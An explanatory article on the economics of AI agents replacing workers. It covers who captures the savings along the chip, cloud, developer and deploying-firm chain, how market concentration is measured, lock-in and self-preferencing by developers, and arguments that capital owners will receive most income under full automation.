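# How AI agents that replace workers could concentrate productive capacity in a few firms

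## What could be concentrated, and how the gains from automation are divided

An AI agent is software that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. While a chatbot answers a question about an invoice, an agent can find the invoice in the accounting system, check it against the order, pay it and write to the supplier about a missing item. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) compare running many agents at once to directing a workforce, which they think sets agents apart from earlier tools.

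Businesses that can buy work from AI agents may buy less of it from people. Money that went to wages would then go to software, and whoever runs the agents would make choices that employees used to make. This could concentrate productive capacity, meaning the labour, machines, software and computing power that produce goods and services, together with control over their use. Economists and AI researchers disagree about who would end up with the income and the control, partly because they use "concentration" to mean several different things.

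### The chain of firms

An agent reaches its user through a chain of companies, each of which pays the one before it. A chip maker designs the specialised processors that AI models run on. A cloud provider fills data centres with those chips and rents out compute, meaning computing hardware and time on it. A frontier developer, one of the few firms that train the most capable models, rents compute to train and run its models. A deploying firm, such as an insurer settling claims, uses the resulting agents to produce the goods or services it sells to the final customer.

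Gambacorta and Shreeti, in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, divide the industry into hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (large general-purpose models that other firms adapt) and applications. Competition varies between these layers. Nvidia serves most of the market for graphics processors, the standard AI chip, according to a passage by the same two economists in Conversable Economist's *The AI Market Ecosystem* (2025). Model development was more competitive, at least for a while. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 16 laboratories whose models had overtaken the original version of GPT-4, the OpenAI model that had led the market a year earlier.

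Firms that deploy AI models pay the developers mostly through fees. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) describes a fine-tuning fee, which a firm pays to have the developer retrain a model on the firm's own data, and an inference fee, which it pays each time it uses the retrained model. Harvey and Thomson Reuters, for example, adapted OpenAI's models with their own legal data and sell the resulting assistants to attorneys.

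Companies at one link sometimes own shares in companies at another, so profit at one link can go to the shareholders of another. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and also sell it compute, resell Claude to their own customers and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the chip makers Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC, together with Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, bought 26 billion dollars of shares alongside the listing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

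### Some terms from economics

Economists divide the income from production into two parts. The labour share goes to workers as wages and benefits. The capital share goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land, software and patents.

Economists use "rent" to mean income above the minimum needed to bring a resource into use. Suppose a cloud provider would have built a data centre expecting to earn 2 dollars an hour per chip, and a shortage lets it charge 5. The extra 3 dollars are rent. Weak competition can also produce rent.

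A markup is the ratio of a price to the cost of producing one more unit. A program that sells for 10 dollars and costs 1 dollar to run for one more user has a markup of ten to one. The seller isn't necessarily earning a rent, because the price may also have to cover the cost of writing the program. AI models are an extreme case because they cost a great deal to train and relatively little to run.

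The elasticity of substitution measures how readily businesses substitute between capital and labour when their relative price changes. If machines become 10 percent cheaper relative to workers and the elasticity is 1.5, businesses use roughly 15 percent more machinery per worker, so spending on machines rises relative to wages and the capital share grows. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only about 5 percent more, which doesn't make up for the lower price, so the labour share grows. Economists call capital and labour gross substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1. An agent that can do a whole job is a much closer substitute for a worker than a machine that needs an operator, so agents could raise the elasticity.

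### One job, followed through the chain

In a hypothetical case, an insurer replaces a claims handler who costs 80,000 dollars a year with an agent that does the same work for 20,000. The displaced handler has no claim to the 60,000 dollars saved each year, but several other parties can claim it. The insurer can keep it as profit, or its customers can receive it as lower premiums. The remaining employees may get some of it as higher pay if they have the bargaining power. The agent's developer can also try to capture it by raising the price, since the insurer will pay up to 80,000 dollars before it goes back to hiring a person.

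Competition at each link determines who gets the gains. Say running the agent costs the developer 3,000 dollars a year, and several developers sell agents of equal quality. A developer that charges 20,000 will lose the insurer to a rival that charges 19,000, and the undercutting continues until the price is close to 3,000. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra thought the market of late 2024 came close to it, with prices that barely covered the developers' variable costs. If insurers compete just as hard with one another, premiums fall as well and policyholders get nearly all the gains. But a developer with no equal could charge 79,000, because insurers would have no better offer.

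The table gives the extreme cases for the 80,000 dollars that used to be a salary.

| Developers | Deploying firms | To the developer and its suppliers | To the deploying firm's owners | To customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many equal rivals | Many rivals | About 3,000 | Almost nothing | About 77,000 |
| Many equal rivals | One dominant firm | About 3,000 | Up to 77,000 | The remainder |
| One without equal | Many rivals | Up to 80,000 | Almost nothing | The remainder |
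| One without equal | One dominant firm | 3,000 plus a bargained part of 77,000 | The other part | Little |

Real markets are somewhere between these rows. Even a monopolist usually lowers its price somewhat when its costs fall, so customers rarely get nothing. The wage limits what a developer with no equal can charge, and that limit can drop. If agents displace many claims handlers and some of those handlers offer to work for 50,000, the developer can't charge more than that for the same work.

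Qian and colleagues formally modeled one such arrangement, in which a single developer sells to two competing deploying firms. As compute gets cheaper in their model, the developer's profits and the customers' gains both rise, while the deploying firms' profits can fall. Stronger competition over quality between the deploying firms also raises the developer's profits and lowers theirs. If there were several equal developers instead of one, the developer's gain might well go to customers.

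Anthropic's prospectus allows a rough estimate of where the insurer's 20,000 dollar payment for the agent goes. In the first half of 2026 the company took in 16.29 billion dollars and spent 8.95 billion on compute, including 2.38 billion to serve customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Hindustan Times reported an operating loss of 693 million. At the same proportions, about 2,900 dollars of the insurer's payment would cover compute to serve the customer, and about 8,100 would cover compute for training, research, internal use and free access to Claude. Roughly 9,900 would go on everything else, including staff, marketing and the cut that cloud platforms take for reselling Claude. These costs total 20,900 dollars, so the developer would have lost about 900.

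These are averages over all of Anthropic's customers, many of whom are chatting with Claude or writing code with it and have replaced nobody. They still show how far a markup can stand from a profit. Anthropic charged nearly seven times what it cost to serve its customers, and still recorded an operating loss. (The much larger net loss of 80.7 billion dollars in Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, is mostly an accounting charge, which arose because the company's rising value made its convertible notes more valuable to the investors who held them.)

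The markup is also new. According to an estimate in Tom's Hardware, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each revenue dollar after serving costs in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. The company has had more demand than compute, so some of the increase may be scarcity rent that will shrink as new data centres open. Anthropic warns that its margins may narrow when new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

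Chip and cloud firms have meanwhile secured a share of the gains from automation in advance. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and had revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It owes Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. If demand for agents is lower than expected, Anthropic's shareholders bear the loss first.

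### Measuring concentration in a market

Industry concentration is the share of a market's sales that goes to its largest firms. The usual measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's market share in percent. The example in the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) has four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which gives 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A market of many tiny firms scores close to zero, and a market with a single seller scores 10,000. US competition authorities generally consider a market between 1,000 and 1,800 moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 highly concentrated.

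Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight, so mergers can raise the index sharply. In ProMarket's *An Explainer on How Market Concentration Is Measured* (2024), a seven-firm market whose largest firm has a 30 percent share scores 1,800. If a firm with 15 percent merges with a firm with 10 percent, the score rises to 2,100. US authorities presume that a merger adding more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market is likely to enhance market power.

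Measured concentration depends on how the market is defined, and agents make the definition difficult. If the market includes only sales of agents, four developers of equal size produce a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,500, which is highly concentrated from the first day. Suppose instead that the market includes all claims handling, whether done by people or agents, and that each human worker counts as a seller with a negligible share. When agents do a fifth of the work, each developer has 5 percent of the market and the index is 100. When they do three fifths, it is 900. It would pass 1,800, the threshold for high concentration, only after agents had taken over about 85 percent of the work. An authority using the wide definition would therefore see no cause for alarm until most of the handlers had been replaced, while one using the narrow definition would raise the alarm when agents were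 still rare. Taking the wide definition to its limit, Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI could do any cognitive task that people can do, the market for foundation models would be the whole economy.

### Four outcomes under one name

Income can move from labour to capital without any firm becoming dominant. In every row of the table, the claims handler's salary disappears, and the money becomes profit or lower prices, apart from what goes to wages at the developer and its suppliers. The profit may even spread widely if pension savers own the shares. Whether the labour share falls across the whole economy depends on what customers do with the money they save and whether people are paid to supply what they buy with it. Sharp and colleagues think agents could speed up a shift towards capital, but they call the evidence so far mixed, and most of it predates autonomous agents.

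Revenue can become concentrated among a few developers because a successful agent can work thousands of jobs at once, while a person can hold only one or two. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), an agent with a large enough lead in reputation could monopolise a labour market in a way no human worker could. But revenue is a poor guide to a developer's profit. Anthropic's revenue grew about fourteenfold in a year and was still less than its operating costs.

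Large firms that deploy agents can outgrow small ones, regardless of who makes the agents. According to Sharp and colleagues, this could happen because a large firm has more proprietary data, which improves its agents and so brings in more users and more data, and because it can afford to run more agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) adds that the obstacles that stop companies from growing without bound seem to come from human limits, and agents may have fewer such limits when they coordinate. A few giant firms could then spread across many industries, although a large firm doesn't necessarily have market power. Cheap agents could also have the opposite effect by letting a start-up run operations that used to need a large staff.

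Some evidence on this predates AI agents. Babina and colleagues, whose work is summarised in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), found that US firms that invested more in AI grew faster, that the gains went mainly to larger firms, and that industry concentration rose alongside. This is a correlation, and growing firms may have had more money to spend on AI.

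Control over production can pass to a few people even when the income from it does not. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that large undertakings have always needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders have had to persuade those people that the work was good, or at least tolerable, which they would not need to do with a workforce of AI agents.

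Control of Anthropic is already more concentrated than its ownership. The public bought 81.3 billion dollars of its shares in November 2026, and Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than 100 billion dollars at the offering price. Yet the seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote through a single special share, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, so public shareholders can outvote neither the founders nor the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

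### The four positions

Writers fall roughly into four camps. Some expect a few frontier developers to supply much of the economy's labour and collect the income workers now earn from it. Others expect the gains to go to owners of capital in general, including AI developers but also whoever owns the chips, land, energy, buildings and companies that agents need. A third camp thinks competition among developers, and among the firms that use their agents, will pass most of the gains on to customers. The fourth doubts that agents will replace people on that scale, because some tasks will still need people, who will be paid to do them.

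## The case that a few AI developers will supply much of the economy's labour

People who expect frontier developers to end up with much of what workers now earn make three claims. The first is that training the best models costs so much that few firms can do it. The second is that agents running on those models will do a large part of the work people are now paid to do. The third is that the few firms supplying these agents will be able to charge far more than the agents cost to run. A developer only has to be big to afford the training, but to charge such high prices it usually has to stay ahead of other developers, which is much harder.

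Some developers aim at this scale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in 2021 that AI would do almost everything within a few decades. Korinek and Vipra note that several laboratories have made it their mission to build a system that can do any cognitive task a person can. They think the firms that control such systems would gain social and political power as well as income.

### Why so few firms can train the best models

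Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into three kinds. It pays once to pre-train a general model on vast amounts of text, again to fine-tune the model for each area of use, and a little each time a customer uses it. Epoch, a research group, estimated that the computing for pre-training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost 130 million dollars. In late 2024 OpenAI charged a dollar for about 100,000 syllables of text from its GPT-4o model, which was probably close to what the text cost to produce. If two developers have the same pre-training bill, the one with ten times as many customers pays a tenth as much per customer, so it can undercut its smaller rival and still break even.

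Developers also save money by working in many industries. One model can edit copy, plan a holiday and check code, so a developer that already sells to insurers can move into law for roughly the cost of fine-tuning. A start-up that trained a model only for lawyers would have to recover the whole cost of pre-training from lawyers.

The number of developers a market can support is roughly the money left over after serving customers, divided by what each developer must spend to keep its model at the frontier. If developers together have 100 billion dollars a year left over, and staying at the frontier costs each of them 10 billion, ten can break even. If the cost of staying at the frontier then triples while the money left over only doubles, six can.

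Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models roughly tripled each year for 15 years, and they say simple extrapolation leads towards trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. (Starting from Gemini Ultra's $130 million, the same rate gives about $350 billion in 2030 and passes $1 trillion in 2031.) They don't expect the trend to last indefinitely, since no sector can outgrow the whole economy for long, and they leave open whether training bills or expected profits will grow faster. If the whole market grew as fast as Anthropic's revenue recently did, about fourteenfold in a year, it could support more developers even if training bills tripled.

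Newcomers also have trouble getting chips, training data and researchers. Nvidia held an estimated 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024, so developers that needed these chips were competing for one company's output. Good public text is running short, and its owners have begun to withhold it. By 2024, 79 percent of US news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collecting software. This favours companies such as Google and Meta, which can train on what people post on their platforms. Developers can generate artificial training data instead, but that takes compute, so it mostly helps firms that already have plenty. Researchers prefer employers with enough compute for ambitious work, and newcomers often have to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders.

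How much the data shortage protects the leaders depends partly on whether data is for sale. *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) surveys the research on competition in AI and concludes that a key factor in whether market power emerges and lasts is whether firms can trade data with one another. A newcomer may be able to raise the money to buy an incumbent's data, but if nobody will sell, it has to collect its own from the few users it has.

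High fixed costs can explain why there are few developers, but they don't guarantee that those developers make money. The economics writer Noah Smith recalls in his April 2026 Noahpinion post *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* that he had recently wondered whether AI would be like airlines or solar power, vital to the economy but barely profitable. Airlines also have large fixed costs, and passengers who see little difference between two carriers choose the cheaper ticket. For a few developers to collect what workers used to earn, something has to stop their customers from switching to a cheaper developer.

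### From many rivals to a few

In 2024 very little was stopping rivals from catching up with the leading AI developer. Korinek and Vipra's first draft, from September 2023, described a market that OpenAI led by a wide margin, but they had to rewrite it within 14 months because so many rivals had caught up. By then users comparing answers preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only 57.7 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no preference. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three 17 months after its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92 percent in less than 20 months. Customers remained more concentrated. OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, together took 69 percent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, and OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue a year later.

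Korinek and Vipra aren't reassured by the price war, because online platforms went through something similar. In the early 2000s many platforms entered each market and lost money for years, each hoping to be the only survivor. Most eventually gave up, and the one or two that survived began to collect monopoly rents. Economists call this market tipping.

AI models share some of the features that let a few firms dominate platform markets. They have similar economies of scale, and people tend to stay with the service they already use. But ChatGPT mostly doesn't get better for each user as others join, the way a social network does. Developers can learn from what their users do, although Korinek and Vipra say this isn't the main source of improvement. They also cite a result by Gans that lagging firms can have the advantage if each extra batch of data adds much less than the one before. Better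 models may help a developer build its next model faster, which could turn a small lead into a large one. Unlike economies of scale, this would work only for a developer that was already ahead.

By mid-2026, the AI market had not tipped towards a few dominant firms. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that specialised developers of language models were still giving the technology giants some competition, that performance was improving and that prices had fallen. It also warns that the structure of AI markets creates significant risks for competition. Another paper on the OECD's AI site, *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), separates firms that use AI from those that develop it. Firms that adopted older, non-generative AI did not gain significantly more market power. Where AI innovation was concentrated in fewer firms, sales were also more concentrated, as pessimists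 would predict, but the correlation doesn't show which caused which.

### What agents add

Agents could make it harder for customers to switch AI providers. A person can change chatbots by doing little more than opening a different page, but an insurer whose agents settle claims has connected them to its records, written security rules for them and trained its staff to supervise them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that customers who have adapted their data, workflows and skills to one provider may face large costs if they move. Sharp and colleagues point out that firms renting a model through an API, the connection over which their software sends it work, may also have little control over when the developer updates it.

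Lock-in of this kind lets a developer raise its price only by as much as it would cost the customer to switch. If equally good claims-handling agents are on sale for about their running cost of 3,000 dollars a year, and switching would cost the insurer the equivalent of 5,000 dollars a year per agent, the current developer can charge about 8,000 dollars. That is well above running costs but only a tenth of the claims handler's old salary, so developers could profit from lock-in alone and still collect far less than the workers earned.

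The data that agents produce could be worth more, depending on who keeps it. If an insurer keeps its claims records to itself, it gains an advantage over other insurers through the feedback loop between data and better agents that Sharp and colleagues describe, and the developer gains nothing except perhaps more sales. If the developer can learn from the agents of a thousand insurers at once, it will know more about settling claims than any of them. Korinek and Vipra expect established companies' records to be valuable for fine-tuning, which gives those companies something to bargain with until they hand the records over.

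Running more agents also helps because they can try different approaches to a problem at the same time. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which extra agents helped most on hard tasks. A developer could run extra agents more cheaply than its customers could. At Anthropic's markup in the first half of 2026, the price a customer paid to run one agent would have covered the cost of running almost seven. This cost advantage shrinks when compute is scarce, because each agent a developer runs for itself takes up capacity it could have sold. Extra agents add less and less if they are alike, since they tend to come up with the same answers. Mixed groups do better in the studies that Sharp and colleagues cite, which gives customers a reason to buy from several developers.

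Smith offers a better reason why customers will pay a high price. In cybersecurity, a bank with a good model can still lose to an attacker with a better one, so both sides need the best model available. He thinks the same may be true of litigation, fraud prevention, quantitative trading and competitive advertising. Anthropic had just delayed the wide release of its Mythos model because the model was so good at finding security flaws, although Smith notes that some people doubted it was as good as claimed.

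In contests like these, a worker's wage no longer limits the price of an agent. A bank that expects to lose 10 million dollars more to fraud with the second-best model than with the best would pay up to 10 million dollars extra for the best, even if the agents replaced nobody. But if two models are equally good, the bank will get their developers to compete on price, however badly it needs one of them. Margins stay high only while one developer is ahead, or while two leaders avoid undercutting each other. Smith thought in April 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had pulled ahead of Meta and xAI, but that followers might catch up if progress slowed.

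Most paid work is also not a contest in this sense. Once an agent settles claims accurately, a slightly more capable one is worth little more to the insurer. Sharp and colleagues expect a "good-enough tier" to serve most basic uses if the gains from better models taper off. Smith's argument is convincing for security and trading, where a few developers could become very rich. But it doesn't explain how they would also receive the money now paid in wages to clerks, bookkeepers and customer-service staff.

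### What one dominant supplier would do to prices and wages

If one developer got far enough ahead, it could collect most of the wages that replaced workers used to earn, without employing anyone to do the work. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that buys all its AI from a single foreign supplier. In one sector, many firms each sell their own version of a product, and AI can replace all of their unskilled workers at once. The other sector, which might include care or teaching, doesn't use AI and takes in the workers who lose their jobs. Their wages fall as more of them arrive, because each additional worker adds less to output.

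The supplier can charge a usage fee for every unit a firm produces and an access fee for using AI at all. A firm will refuse if it can do better by going back to human workers. Athey and Scott Morton work out the highest usage fee that firms will accept:

usage fee ≤ c × (F / (F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − s

Here c is the cost of making one unit with people at current wages, and s is the part of that cost that goes to skilled workers, whom the firm needs either way. The access fee is φ, and F is the firm's other fixed cost. The elasticity σ measures how readily customers switch between firms' products.

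Suppose a unit costs 10 dollars to make, 4 for skilled workers and 6 for unskilled ones. With σ at 5, firms add a markup of 25 percent and charge 12.50. After AI replaces the unskilled workers, their wages fall by a fifth, so a firm that went back to hiring them would pay 4.80 per unit. With no access fee, the formula limits the AI supplier's charge to the same 4.80. Firms' costs are then 8.80 and they charge 11 dollars, so customers save 1.50 per unit and the supplier collects 4.80. If competition had pushed the usage fee down to 50 cents, the price would have been about 5.60.

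An access fee causes harm by keeping firms out of the market. If the fee is as large as a firm's other fixed costs and national income stays the same, the market can support only half as many firms. The supplier would then have to lower the usage fee to about 3.40 to keep the remaining firms from going back to human workers. In the model, a monopolist usually charges as much as firms will pay. In a later version of the paper, Athey and Scott Morton find that it typically uses both fees and raises one if a regulator caps the other.

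Workers can lose once when AI takes their jobs and again when the fee for AI rises. In standard models, a higher fee would help them, because firms would hire some of them back. In this model, firms either adopt AI or they don't, so a small rise in the fee brings back no jobs and still makes the product more expensive for the people who lost them.

Athey and Scott Morton built this model to show how market power works and did not estimate it from data. Much of the harm to the country arises because the supplier's profits go abroad. The United States, where the leading developers are based, would keep many of those profits. But someone who loses a job and owns no shares is in much the same position whether the profits go to California or overseas, and Athey and Scott Morton say the model may also fit countries whose AI profits don't circulate widely. The assumption of a single supplier matters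 more. With two equally good suppliers, the fee would fall towards the running cost, and they say open models and fast followers could limit an incumbent's power.

A developer with that much power might also choose not to use all of it. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) calculate what a developer should charge if it cares about the public as well as about profit. One that values general welfare should charge close to its running costs, because the gains from cheap AI outweigh the harm to displaced workers. One that mainly wants to keep the labour market stable should at first charge more than a profit-maximising firm would, especially if its AI would replace low-paid workers. So a high price isn't proof of greed, although the developer would keep the extra money per agent either way. (Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

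### Renting out agents or competing with the customers

AI developers could run businesses with their agents instead of renting the agents out. A developer that rents agents to insurers earns a fee, and the insurers keep their policyholders, licences and any profit they can make. If the developer instead set up an insurance company, ran it with its own agents and sold policies directly, it would also take the insurers' profits, and it would decide what to produce and for whom. Productive capacity, as well as the income from it, would then be moving to the developer.

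Some of this is already happening in software. Google and Microsoft have built AI into their office programs, and Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code, while renting its models to companies that make competing ones. Customers can benefit when one company makes both the model and the product, because they pay one profit margin instead of two. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a developer that merges with a firm using its model. The merged company no longer pays a licence fee, so it has more reason to invest in adapting the model, but it is also tied to that model when a newcomer's might be cheaper to adapt.

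A developer with no close rival has the least need to enter its customers' markets. If insurers compete hard with one another, for example, the developer already collects nearly all the savings from using its agents through its fee. To become an insurer, it would need a licence, money to pay claims and staff who know the business, and it would gain only the industry's small profits. It has more to gain by entering an industry where a few firms make large profits. Entry is also attractive to a developer whose rivals have pushed the price of renting agents down to cost, because a finished product may still earn a margin.

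A developer that competes with its own customers may also be tempted to give them worse service. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a developer that can give rival products slower service or fewer features than its own. Suppose the developer earns $5 from each user of a rival product built on its model and $20 from each user of its own product. If worse service drives users away from the rival, the developer gains $15 for each one who switches to its product and loses $5 for each one who goes elsewhere, so it profits if more than a quarter of the departing users switch to its product.

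In Besanson's model, a developer is more tempted to give rivals poor service when it earns more profit on its own product. It is less tempted when it charges more for access to its AI model, since it then has more to lose, or when rivals can easily move to another developer. This weakens the pessimists' case, because the close competition that keeps access prices low also gives badly treated customers somewhere to go. Poor service is therefore most profitable where access is cheap but customers can't easily switch, for example because they built their product around one model's particular features.

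Besanson's rough ranking suggests that Google and OpenAI have the strongest incentives to disadvantage rivals. He considers Anthropic a low risk in consumer products and a higher one in coding agents for businesses. He describes these as comparisons under stated assumptions, not measurements, and his model includes only one developer. He explains when mistreating customers would be profitable but doesn't show that any developer has done so.

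A developer can also keep its best model from its rivals. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone but, for security reasons, limited the more capable Mythos Preview to selected partners. A developer could do the same to favour its own products. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which gave them a head start over their competitors. Besanson thinks this kind of advantage lasts longer than one gained by giving rivals slower service, because competition between ordinary models doesn't erode it. But it ends when another developer releases a model as good.

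A large company can have power over the firms that depend on it even without a lead over its rivals, but that company may not be an AI developer. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that several competing models can run on the same cloud or the same make of chip, so a customer may switch developers and still pay the same cloud provider or chipmaker. Developers can depend on these companies too. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2024 while building its own models, and Korinek and Vipra thought it could use that position to strangle OpenAI.

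## The case that the gains will go to owners of capital in general

Chip makers and cloud providers can profit from AI agents whichever developer has the best model. So can owners of the power plants, land and buildings that agents need, and shareholders in firms that replace staff with agents. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch and Stanford, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that owners of capital will eventually receive almost all income if machines become able to do all work. They build on Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which they think was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

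### Why growing fortunes used to raise wages

Piketty argued that large fortunes tend to outgrow the economy. If a family earns 5 percent a year on its fortune and spends a fifth of that return, the fortune grows by 4 percent a year. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year, the fortune doubles relative to the economy about every 36 years. Economists often summarize the argument as "r − g", the return on wealth minus the growth rate. Piketty added that rich people save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns than poor people, so in his account the gap keeps widening until a war or a spendthrift heir destroys the fortune.

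Trammell and Patel object that this leaves out how returns change as fortunes grow. When the rich buy more machines and the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less to output and earns less for its owner, just as a carpenter with two hands gets little from a third hammer. Wages rise because workers are more valuable when they have more machines to use. Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to people who own all the oases in a desert. One owner who digs a new well gets richer, but if they all keep digging, the price of water falls so far that together they earn less than before.

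This holds only if capital and labour are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Piketty thought it was above 1, because in Britain and France both capital relative to output and capital's share of income were lower in the mid-twentieth century than before or since. If capital and labour were complements, scarcer capital should have earned a larger share. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite Rognlie, who corrected for depreciation and relative prices, excluded housing, and found that the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions.

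Better evidence comes from the kind of technology people invent. If a firm had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that did the same job equally well, making the robots 1 percent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent more efficient. Inventors would then concentrate on getting more out of machines. In practice they mostly try to save labour, which suggests labour is the scarce input.

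### What the elasticity does to income shares

Economists often assume that the elasticity, s, stays constant as capital accumulates. The split of income then follows a short formula:

capital income / labour income = B × (K/L)^((s − 1)/s)

K/L is capital per worker, and B is a constant that depends on the technology. If s is below 1, the exponent is negative and capital's share falls as capital accumulates. If s is above 1, the exponent is positive and the share rises. If s is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and the share stays the same.

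Suppose capital starts with 40 percent of income, so the ratio of capital income to labour income is two thirds, and capital per worker then quadruples. If s is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls by three quarters to one sixth and capital's share drops to about 14 percent. If s is 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio doubles to four thirds and capital's share rises to about 57 percent. The table also gives the effects on wages and on the return that each machine earns, with the technology unchanged.

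| Elasticity | Capital share | Change in wages | Change in return per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | +104% | −87% |
| 1 | 40% | +74% | −56% |
| 2 | 57% | +40% | −30% |
| 5 | 67% | +16% | −12% |

Wages rise in every row. In this formula, accumulation alone doesn't make workers poorer, even when their share of income is shrinking, and Trammell and Patel say that wages could be very high in the world they describe. But a wage can't stay above the cost of a machine that does the same job equally well. If claims-handling agents cost 20,000 dollars a year and later 3,000, a claims handler with nothing else to offer has to accept less each time. The wage falls because machines get better or cheaper, which changes B, and not because there are more of them.

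### If machines could do all the work

Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. Some people, such as concert pianists, could still work, as long as audiences didn't spend more and more of their money on them as everything else got cheaper. Trammell and Patel don't predict when this will happen. They cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median date for machines that can do all human work was just after 2100, with a 25 percent chance by 2058. The researchers answered the survey before AI agents could do much.

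Under full automation, an additional robot can produce output without a worker to operate it, and robots can build more robots. The return on capital therefore no longer falls towards zero as capital accumulates, and capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent.

Owners of capital could receive the gains even if no firm had market power. Suppose competition among developers and among insurers saves policyholders 77,000 dollars of the claims handler's old salary, and they spend it in restaurants. Today a good part of a restaurant bill goes to cooks and waiters. If robots did the cooking and serving, that part would go to the owners of the robots, the building and the land, who would spend some of it on electricity and replacement robots that other machines had produced. The money could change hands many times without anyone receiving it as a wage.

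Competition between developers would still affect which owners get the money. Trammell and Patel expect much of it to go to people other than the developers, because most of the profit from past technologies went to the owners of things that complemented them. Railways, for example, did more for people who could now ship their goods cheaply than for railway owners. They also say that developers tend to get more than the average firm.

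### Who owns the capital

The effect on inequality depends on how widely people own capital, and ownership is much less equal than income. Trammell and Patel measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

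People hold different mixes of assets, however. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to gain little from automation, because they play no part in making chips, robots or electricity, and expect company shares to gain much more. By their figures for 2023, the wealthiest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households held, the next 9 percent owned 39 percent, and the bottom half owned 1 percent. This gives a Gini coefficient for share ownership of at least roughly 0.9, and probably well above that, since ownership within the top 1 percent is also very unequal.

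If the insurer paid out the 60,000 dollars a year it saved by replacing its claims handler to American households in those proportions, the wealthiest 1 percent would receive 32,400 dollars and the poorer half of the country would receive 600 dollars. The claims handler might own a few shares through a pension plan, but the income from them would replace very little of the lost salary.

Trammell and Patel put the proportion of Americans with no shares at 42 percent in 2022. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Incomes are up, but debt payments are squeezing more households*, the Federal Reserve's latest survey found that 56 percent of families owned shares in 2025, directly or through investment accounts, which means the proportion without any had risen to 44 percent.

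In the same survey, median net worth rose by 2 percent after inflation. Among the richest tenth of families it rose by 31 percent, to 3.6 million dollars, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*. The article attributes many of the recent gains in wealth to the stock market. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) also reports that income inequality fell slightly, because incomes rose modestly towards the bottom and fell towards the top. The survey doesn't measure how much AI contributed to the widening gap in wealth or the narrowing gap in incomes.

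### Why the gap could keep widening

If everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and had no shocks to their wealth, income inequality would settle at a high level after full automation. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. They expect the actual figure to be higher because the rich will probably keep saving at higher rates and earning higher returns.

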